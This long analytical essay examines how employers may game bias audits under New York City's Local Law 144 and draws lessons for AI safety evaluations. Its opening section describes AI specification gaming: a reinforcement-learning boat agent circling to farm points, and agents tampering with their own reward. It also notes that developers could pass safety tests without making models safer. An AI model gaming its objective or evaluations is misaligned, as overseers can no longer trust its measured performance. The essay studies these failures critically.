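# How organizations game fairness audits, and what this implies for AI safety evaluations

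## Specification gaming, fairness metrics and the standard of evidence

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated measure of a goal without achieving the goal. AI researchers mostly use the term for models, but organizations do it too, and fairness audits give them many opportunities. A fairness audit, or bias audit, tests whether a system's outcomes differ between demographic groups, and an outside party usually carries it out. Employers, lenders and advertising platforms face this question about software that ranks applicants, approves loans or decides who sees an advertisement. A company can pass such an audit while the underlying disparity remains.

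Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use safety evaluations to decide on release and safeguards. These evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. A good result stands in for safety much as a fairness metric stands in for fair treatment, and a developer that controls the test may have some of the same freedom to pass it without making the model safer. Fairness measurement has a longer public record (US guidelines on it date from 1978), so it is a reasonable place to learn how organizations game a measure and how hard that is to prove.

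### From a boat race to a regulator

The classic illustration comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. Human players see the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

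The points were a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 such cases in *Specification gaming* and attributed them to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also warned that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a proxy that has worked so far can fail when a better algorithm optimizes for it.

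A proxy is unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that when an agent can choose among all possible policies, including those that mix actions at random, a proxy and an objective can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or, trivially, if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the objective does. A constant proxy is useless as a target because it gives the same score whatever the agent does. But if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, some useful and unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem is about formal reward functions and proves nothing about companies, but it suggests examining how many choices the party under test gets to make.

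The same problem can arise when a regulator sets a goal for a company, such as that its hiring software should not discriminate. Nobody can measure that directly, so the regulator picks a proxy, such as the rate at which the software advances women compared with men. The company then has a reason to improve the proxy, and it can do so by treating applicants more fairly or in some cheaper way. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, adds that the distortion is worst for results close to a decision threshold.

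The analogy fails in one important respect, which is intent. The boat-racing program had only points to go on, so nobody needs to ask what it intended. A company's staff can read the purpose of a law as well as its formula, and they may or may not know that meeting the formula no longer serves that purpose. Judging the company therefore requires asking what its staff knew and intended.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

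New York's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools, supplies the clearest official definitions. They appear in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward in the hiring process. Its impact ratio is that selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. (For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the department substitutes a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.)

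*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each by the higher rate, 0.5, gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

That 0.8 is the most watched number in American employment testing. Under the four-fifths rule, published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. The example is exactly at the threshold. If the software had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, which agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

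The four-fifths rule is not a strict cutoff. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. In the example, the impact ratio is 0.8 whether each group has a hundred applicants or a thousand. With a hundred in each group, a tool that selects men and women at the same underlying rate would produce a gap at least that wide about 16 percent of the time, by a standard two-sample test. With a thousand in each group and the same observed rates, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

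The ratio also depends on how finely an auditor divides people into groups. In the department's illustrative audit, the ratio is 0.979 for women against men, and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84. When the same applicants are divided by both sex and race, the ratio drops to 0.789 for one group, Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

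Demographic parity and disparate impact are often confused with the four-fifths rule. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 1. It is stricter than the 0.8 standard, and in the example it would require the tool to advance women and men at the same rate. Disparate impact is a legal concept that covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. Wright and colleagues observe that in practice people largely equate it with a ratio below 0.8, but the legal test has further steps. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* (2026), a plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate effect. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still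 win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step.

The 0.8 ratio also leaves out who applied and who got the job. If the wording of the job advertisement had put off half the women, 50 would have applied, 20 would have advanced, and the ratio would still be 0.8. The formula misses this, although the EEOC guidelines treat an employer's disproportionate discouragement of applicants as a reason to find adverse impact even where the gap in rates is small. A manager could also interview the 50 men and 40 women who advanced and hire only men without changing the tool's result. Gerchick and colleagues argue more generally that hiring involves human decision-makers and several interconnected tools, so an audit of one tool in isolation is incomplete.

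An impact ratio also does not measure whether the software picks applicants who will do the job well. The federal guidelines call this validity, and one way to show it is with data demonstrating that a selection procedure predicts important elements of job performance. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless as a hiring tool.

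Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer must publish the ratios, but the law does not forbid the use of a tool that scores badly. The pressure to reach 0.8 comes from federal discrimination law and the prospect of lawsuits, so the target and the formula for the ratios come from different authorities. Wright and colleagues describe employers and developers as having strong incentives to aim for that threshold.

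The federal part of that arrangement is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unlawful and unconstitutional. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The commission has proposed to rescind the guidelines, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. New York's formula does not depend on the outcome because the city wrote the definitions into its own rule.

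The Justice Department's argument is a version of Goodhart's law. Government lawyers, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), contend that the prevailing reading of disparate impact "spurs employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking to avoid liability". On this view, the proxy does harm because companies adjust hiring by race to keep a ratio acceptable. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the federal employment agencies reject the legal conclusion. They reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as enforceable together, and that the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The two sides disagree about the law and about which distortion is worse, but both positions are compatible with employers responding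 to the number.

### Three grades of evidence

If a company meets a fairness metric's target and the disparity remains, that establishes an effect but not that anyone intended it. Evidence of intent comes in three grades.

The strongest grade, *deliberate*, applies when records or official findings show that people in the organization set out to satisfy the measure while leaving the goal unmet. *Intent unknown* applies when the organization satisfies the measure but the disparity remains, and no evidence shows why. *Possible only* applies to a loophole that nobody is known to have used.

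The hiring example illustrates all of them. Suppose the software advanced 39 women, and someone added a fortieth to bring the ratio up to 0.8. If a surviving internal message shows a manager asking for this, the case is deliberate. If only the final figures survive, intent is unknown, because the figures would be the same if the software had advanced 40 women on its own. If a critic points out that an employer could easily do this, but there is no sign that any has, the manoeuvre is only possible.

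Audit results alone rarely show whether an organization gamed its audit. Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios in published New York audits and found only nine below 0.8, which looks suspicious. Employers with flattering audits may be more willing to publish them, or the figures may contain measurement errors. It may also be that almost none of these employers used a tool that falls short, though the researchers thought this unlikely. They wrote that they could "only speculate", which seems right, because the data fit all three explanations and these imply very different degrees of blame.

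Intent makes no difference to an applicant who loses an interview, and the law partly reflects this. An employer can be liable for disparate impact even if none of its procedures explicitly discriminates. Intent does matter when choosing a remedy. Penalties may deter a company from rigging a measure on purpose, but they do little when an honest company has a bad metric and needs a better one.

Proving intent usually requires internal records, obtained through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak. The number of known deliberate cases is therefore a minimum, and a lack of proof elsewhere is weak evidence of innocence. But counting every unexplained gap as gaming would be worse, because the accusation would then fit any company whose numbers looked good.

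### The objection that compliance is not gaming

A company's lawyer might object to calling its conduct "gaming". The company read the rule, did what it required and published the result. If the rule fails to capture what the legislature wanted, the legislature can change it. Calling the conduct "gaming" holds the company to an unwritten standard, which a business cannot plan around. For example, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool does not violate New York's Local Law 144, though it may have a problem under other laws.

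This is a good objection, and AI researchers are in no position to dismiss it, since Krakovna and colleagues also blame the specification when models game it. The objection is strongest when the rule-maker writes the rule alone and the company only responds to it, which is often not the case. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers tend to assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification. That is true of software confined to a simulator, but an agent acting in the real world may be able to change its objective or how its score is recorded, which the researchers call reward tampering.

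Companies can lawfully do something similar by helping to write the rule. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its rule twice after comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, and the first revision changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus". Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Lara Groves and colleagues which found that industry lobbying shaped both that definition and the law's lack of attention to characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age. Companies can also control the measurement. In the department's example of an audit, the software vendor collects the applicant data and gives it to the auditor.

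A company that has done either of these things can comply with the rule and still bear some responsibility for the gap between the rule and the goal, unlike the boat-racing program, which had no influence over where the targets were placed.

The reply has limits. Commenting on a draft rule is an ordinary part of lawmaking, advocacy groups did it too, and some of the later changes in New York made the rule stricter. The final version broadened the definition of machine learning and required auditors to report how many people they had left out because their sex or race was unknown. Evidence of lobbying by an industry also doesn't show that a particular employer took part. Where a company had no hand in the rule and no control over the measurement, the objection succeeds, because the specification failed and the company complied with the rule.

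## Deciding whether a hiring tool must be audited

An employer in New York decides privately whether Local Law 144 covers its hiring software, before it picks an auditor or hands over any data. It can escape measurement at this point by concluding that the law does not apply, and then nobody outside the company will see an impact ratio. The evidence on these decisions is poor because outsiders mostly have to interpret the absence of documents.

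New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer or employment agency to use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

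The law sets no pass mark. It also does not require the vendor that built the tool to audit it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). There is no public repository of audits, so anyone who wants to compare them has to search employers' websites one at a time. The notice must let candidates ask for an alternative selection process, but as Wright and colleagues point out, the employer need not grant one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

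### What counts as substantial assistance

The law covers only software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. Under the city's final rule, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets its output overrule a conclusion the employer reached some other way, including by human judgment.

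Suppose two employers license the same résumé-scoring program, and each combines its score with a recruiter's rating and a skills test. The first employer gives the score 40 percent of the total weight and the other two criteria 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so the score doesn't outweigh the other criteria and the employer doesn't need an audit. Someone who applies to both companies might find an audit of the program on one website and no mention of it on the other. Wright and colleagues also observe that the legal status of identical software depends on how each employer describes its internal process.

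Employers can also easily rearrange the weights. Suppose an employer gives 40 percent to the software's score, 30 percent to years of experience and 30 percent to the relevance of that experience. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer merges the last two into one "experience" criterion worth 60 percent, the score is no longer the heaviest. On a literal reading, the tool is now outside the law, although every applicant's total is unchanged.

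A criterion can also have the most weight without having the most influence. Suppose the software's score counts for 40 percent and ranges from 0 to 100, while a recruiter's rating counts for 60 percent but always falls between 70 and 75. The recruiter can separate two applicants by at most 3 points (60 percent of 5), while the software can separate them by up to 40. The software practically decides the order, even though the recruiter's rating has more weight. There is no evidence that any employer has set up its criteria in either of these ways to avoid an audit.

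Many offices would have no weights to rearrange, because a recruiter looks at a score next to a résumé and forms a view, and nobody records how much the score mattered. The employer's own account of its process may then be the only evidence about whether the law applies.

Hiring tools can fall outside the law for other reasons. The rule covers only software in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their importance, so a scoring formula that staff wrote entirely by hand does not count. The job must also be linked to an office in the city. DCWP excludes software that scans a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. Local Law 144 would therefore not require an audit of a program that an employer uses to decide whom to invite, even if the program were biased.

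The city's decision to define the law's scope by how employers use a score has some advantages. It spares employers who barely use the score the cost of an audit, and it gives others a reason to rely less on software. Wright and colleagues accept that it may have this second effect, but they would prefer the law to cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. More employers would then have to pay for audits, including some whose recruiters hardly look at the score. But an outsider could tell whether the law applies by looking at the software, which seems worth the extra cost if the law is meant to provide transparency.

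### What a missing audit means

In late October and early November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for evidence of compliance. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

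These counts could be too high or too low. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. A follow-up survey found two audit reports that the search had missed. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the rate. The rest of the list came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the counts are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

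The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of these employers used a covered tool. If only 14 of the 267 did, then every one of them posted its audit. If half did, only about a tenth complied. The researchers call this *null compliance*: a state of public knowledge in which a missing audit cannot count as a violation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the law applied. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, which differ a great deal in how blameworthy they are:

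| Why nothing is visible | Would this break Local Law 144? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and withholds it to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
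| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, depending on how hard they are to find |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool was not an AEDT. Several companies assured applicants on their websites that they did not rely *solely* on such tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose output counts for more than any other criterion. The claim could be a deliberate legal strategy or a mistake by someone in human resources who had not read the rule.

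The low posting rate is consistent with evasion but does not prove it. Nobody has shown that any of the 373 employers without a posted audit used a covered tool, let alone one that disadvantaged any group.

There is better evidence that some employers completed audits but did not publish them. In interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, several audit providers said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took its audit down before their search began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it no longer had to post an audit.

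The auditors' accounts come closest to showing deliberate evasion, because they describe clients who had a finished audit and chose to withhold it. But the accounts are anonymous recollections from people who sell audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. No client's records have become public, and the motive is an inference. I would therefore classify the intent in these cases as unknown, though I find them more suspicious than the missing audits.

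An employer that keeps using a covered tool without posting the audit results violates both the letter and the purpose of the law, so withholding an audit is also not specification gaming in the strict sense. An employer that rearranges its criteria until the tool falls outside the definition does satisfy the letter of the law.

### The odds of a penalty

A company may pay for an audit and then hide it because publishing the results carries legal risk. A plaintiff's lawyer can use an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a discrimination case, and posting the ratio shows it to every rejected applicant. No federal body has offered employers a safe harbour for results they publish under a local law. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing the audit.

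They put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and write that a discrimination case can cost much more. Their example doesn't support this well, because the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled an age-discrimination case over its screening software for $365,000, less than the maximum annual penalty. But an employer would compare the cost of a lawsuit with the penalty it expects to pay, which was close to nothing for the law's first two years.

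In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP received only two complaints about AEDTs during the audited period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

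Better call routing would solve only part of this problem. DCWP asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and details of any notice they received. An applicant whose employer never sent a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, so sending no notice is harder to report than sending an inadequate one, even though it is the worse violation.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. This is strong evidence that the agency checked badly, but not that employers used the scope rule to avoid audits, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The 17 violations are also unproven, and a single company may account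 for several of them.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, given how little the agency could have seen. The claim about resources is more persuasive, because the commissioner at the time had told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

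It is unclear whether the agency can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it may but rarely does. The statute's enforcement section lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not mention inspections.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and technical help in reviewing audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. These refusals matter most for the scope rule, because an employer that wrongly exempts itself posts nothing on its website to review.

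DCWP became larger and more combative in 2026, but the law stayed the same. In May, Commissioner Levine told the Council that the agency had an authorized staff of 561, its highest ever, although only 409 of those posts were filled (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). None of the enforcement actions he listed, which involved delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, among others, came under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement, named algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's priorities, and advised companies to inventory their AEDTs.

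As of August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's official page on the law, listed no amendment to the law or its rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) summarizes a bill, introduced in the Council in May, that would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. The bill was still in committee in June. Neither measure changes who decides whether a tool is covered.

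### The odds of a lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the most prominent test of liability for hiring software. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). By September the plaintiffs were seeking to proceed as a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

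On November 10 Workday filed two motions, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes nationwide classes that the company says could include millions of applicants. The other asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, a group the court provisionally allowed in May 2025. If Workday succeeds, those people would have to sue individually, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), which gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. The motions concern who may sue together, and ruling on them would not settle whether the software discriminated.

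Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters decide and the software only helps. Both statements may be true of the same rejected applicant. Mills reports that Connecticut has ruled out one argument of this kind by barring employers, since October 2026, from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

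Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. To belong to the group, they must show that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. A notice like the one Local Law 144 requires would help an applicant show this, so an employer or its vendor has another reason to prefer that the law not apply.

Federal agencies are becoming less likely to bring cases, now that the Justice Department has called the four-fifths guidelines unlawful and the EEOC has proposed to rescind them. If the agencies stop bringing disparate-impact cases, an employer has less to fear from publishing a low ratio but also less reason to replace the tool that produced it. Employers still face the threat of private lawsuits, because Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue and the age claim against Workday rests on a separate statute, the Age Discrimination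 in Employment Act.

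## Choosing the data and the cut-off in New York's bias audits

Once an employer accepts that Local Law 144 covers its hiring software, it must decide with its vendor and auditor which applicants to count. If the software produces scores, the audit also needs a cut-off between success and failure. The city's rules fix the formula for the impact ratio but leave many of these choices open, and those choices can move the ratio above or below 0.8.

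Gerchick and colleagues have the fullest evidence of what employers and auditors chose. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024, and found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. One report can cover several tools or jobs, so they counted each tool and position separately, which gave 116 audits. They probably missed some, partly because some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

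### Counting ratios and counting audits

In 53 percent of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports that 96 percent of ratios were above that threshold, though its own count of low ratios implies nearly 98 percent. Either figure is compatible with the 53 percent because each audit contains many ratios.

A full audit under the city's categories has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. One ratio in each of these three sets is 1 by definition, because the formula compares the most-selected group with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 56 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios within an audit are not independent, so this calculation shows only that both findings can be true. The samples also differ, since Wright and colleagues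 had 13 distinct reports from the law's first months.

Gerchick and colleagues also treated the sex, race and combined results for each tool as separate sets, and 23 percent of those sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. In 41 percent of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured a group of White applicants over a group of non-White applicants by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern.

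Chance probably explains some of the low ratios. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates its rule with a hypothetical audit of 168 applicants, in which the 14 combined groups have between 4 and 20 members each. Ten of the 14 ratios are below 0.8, although the ratio for women as a whole is 0.82. A tool that ignored race and sex would often produce similar results, because rates in tiny groups vary widely by chance and the formula compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. The 53 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of tools that discriminate.

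About 60 audits with at least one unfavourable ratio were on public websites by late 2024. This weakens the suspicion, which Consumer Reports' *New Research* attributes to Wright and colleagues, that employers withhold audits that show bias, though employers may still be hiding their worst results.

### The city's rules on data

A bias audit normally uses what the city calls historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. Anything else, including invented applicants, is test data. Of the 44 reports, 75 percent used historical data and 16 percent used test data. For the other 9 percent, the researchers could not tell. The city's final rule and DCWP's published answers draw these lines:

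| Choice | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Using other employers' applicants | If the employer also gives the auditor its own records, or has never used the tool | If it has used the tool and keeps its records back |
| Using test data | If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit | If the employer has enough real records |
| Using only some periods or regions | With an explanation of the data | With no account of where the data came from |
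| Leaving out a group's impact ratio | If the group is under 2 percent of the data and the summary gives a reason, the group's size and its rate | If the group is larger |
| Handling applicants of unknown race or sex | Leaving them out and reporting how many there were | Guessing their race or sex |
| Picking the comparison group | The group with the highest rate | Any other group |

### Pooled data and identical results

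An employer may rely on an audit that pools applicants from many companies, and DCWP does not require those companies to have hired for similar jobs. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's own share of the pool. Gerchick and colleagues report that readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Suppose an employer uses a tool with a strict cut-off and advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Its own impact ratio is 0.5. The employer then pools its data with other employers that together advanced half of 1,900 men and half of 1,900 women. The pooled rates are 49.5 percent for men and 48.5 percent for women, so the employer can lawfully post a ratio of 0.98.

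Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose one employer advances 60 percent of both its male and female applicants, and another advances 20 percent of both. If 300 men and 100 women apply to the first, and 100 men and 300 women apply to the second, the pooled rates are 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women. The pooled ratio is 0.6, even though each employer's ratio is 1.

Pooling is reasonable for a small employer, which may not have enough applicants to distinguish bias from chance, and for an employer that has never used a tool and so has no records. But an employer with three years of ample data is also allowed to post a pooled result without publishing its own ratio next to it.

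Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits from different employers, which they call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. All the audits with silent duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. The researchers could not establish why the duplicates occurred. The city's notice says that several employers may rely on the same audit if they provide whatever historical data they have. Identical results are therefore lawful if each employer handed over its records, but the published audits do not show whether it did. Wright and colleagues, who had also noticed duplicates, argue that each employer must publish a unique report because each has to contribute its own data, which seems too strict a reading given the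 city's notice.

### Choosing the period and the place

The rules do not say how recent the historical data must be or where it must come from. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some appeared to use data from the same period as the original. An employer that reuses data this way has a new audit every year, as the law requires, but learns nothing about how the tool has behaved since the last one.

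Some audits may not describe New York applicants at all. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the population breakdowns in some published audits suggested that the data came from elsewhere. They do not name the audits, and both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law. National data would still be lawful, and it may be the obvious choice for a vendor with customers across the country.

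The same freedom would allow deliberate selection. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits. One auditor said that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that they would never do so themselves. Another said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after early results indicated a problem. Those clients may have hoped that more data would improve the result, or they may have been cautious about handing over personal records. Nobody has shown that an employer selected rows or dates to improve a ratio, so deliberate selection is only a possibility.

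### Test data

DCWP has set no requirements for test data, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". If an auditor uses test data instead of historical data, the audit summary only has to explain that choice and how the test data was produced.

The results vary a great deal in quality. Gerchick and colleagues cite an audit in which Conductor AI evaluated a tool from the company Landed using applicant scores generated with a random-number function in Python. If every group's scores come from the same random distribution, about half of each group will land above the median and every ratio will approach 1 as the sample grows. This would happen however biased the real tool was, because the tool did not produce the scores. In another audit, of an image-analysis system from HackerRank, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group. The system may treat those test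 cases alike, but that is weak evidence about how it treats actual applicants.

DCWP's silence makes it hard to say whether random scores break the rules. But the law requires an audit to assess the tool's disparate impact, and an audit of random numbers doesn't assess the tool at all. The stronger reading is that such an audit fails the statute even if it satisfies the rule on test data. The intent is unknown, though, and the use of the function was not hidden, which suggests incompetence at least as much as gaming.

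Constructing the test data more carefully would still leave the auditor with a lot of influence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that it can be constructed in several ways, which could lead to very different results. They also note that the city does not explain what makes an audit "statistically significant". The phrase is odd, because statisticians apply it to a difference between groups, and a large audit of a perfectly fair tool should usually find no significant difference. DCWP presumably means that an audit needs enough data, and it lets the auditor decide how much is enough.

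This gives employers a lawful way to avoid an audit based on real applicants' data. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex has no usable records, however many people apply. DCWP lets these employers use test data, for which it has set no standards. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients did not collect this information because it was sensitive, and then claimed that their tools could not be biased. These clients seem confused, and there is no evidence that anyone stopped collecting demographic data in order to qualify for an audit using test data. Only 16 percent of reports used test data, so this problem is also less common than the problems with historical data.

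### Groups below 2 percent

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the city's larger illustrative audit, the only ratio below the 0.8 threshold is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7 percent, so the auditor could lawfully omit their ratio. The lowest remaining ratio would then be 0.806, for Black men.

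Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. It can also affect larger groups. In the 2020 census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce, women of two or more races were 1.83 percent of New York's population and men 1.57 percent. If applicants matched the population, people of two or more races would appear in the table for race but could be left out of the table that combines race with sex.

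Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exclusion because it removes people whom the law is supposed to protect. But a ratio calculated from 17 people is weak evidence about a tool, and publishing it could make the tool look more or less biased than it is. The existing rule is a reasonable compromise because the summary must still list an excluded group's size and selection rate. Readers can calculate the ratio from these and see how few people it is based on.

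### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the audit leaves them out of its ratios, which creates a much larger gap than the 2 percent exclusion. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83 percent of audits reported missing demographic information for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter. For a given group, let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to it, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie in this range:

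s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives limits on the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5. The audit reports a ratio of 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If another 60 applicants did not state their group, the group's lowest possible rate is 45/160, or 0.28, and its highest is 105/160, or 0.66. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31. At the upper end, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the former comparison group would have a ratio of 0.76.

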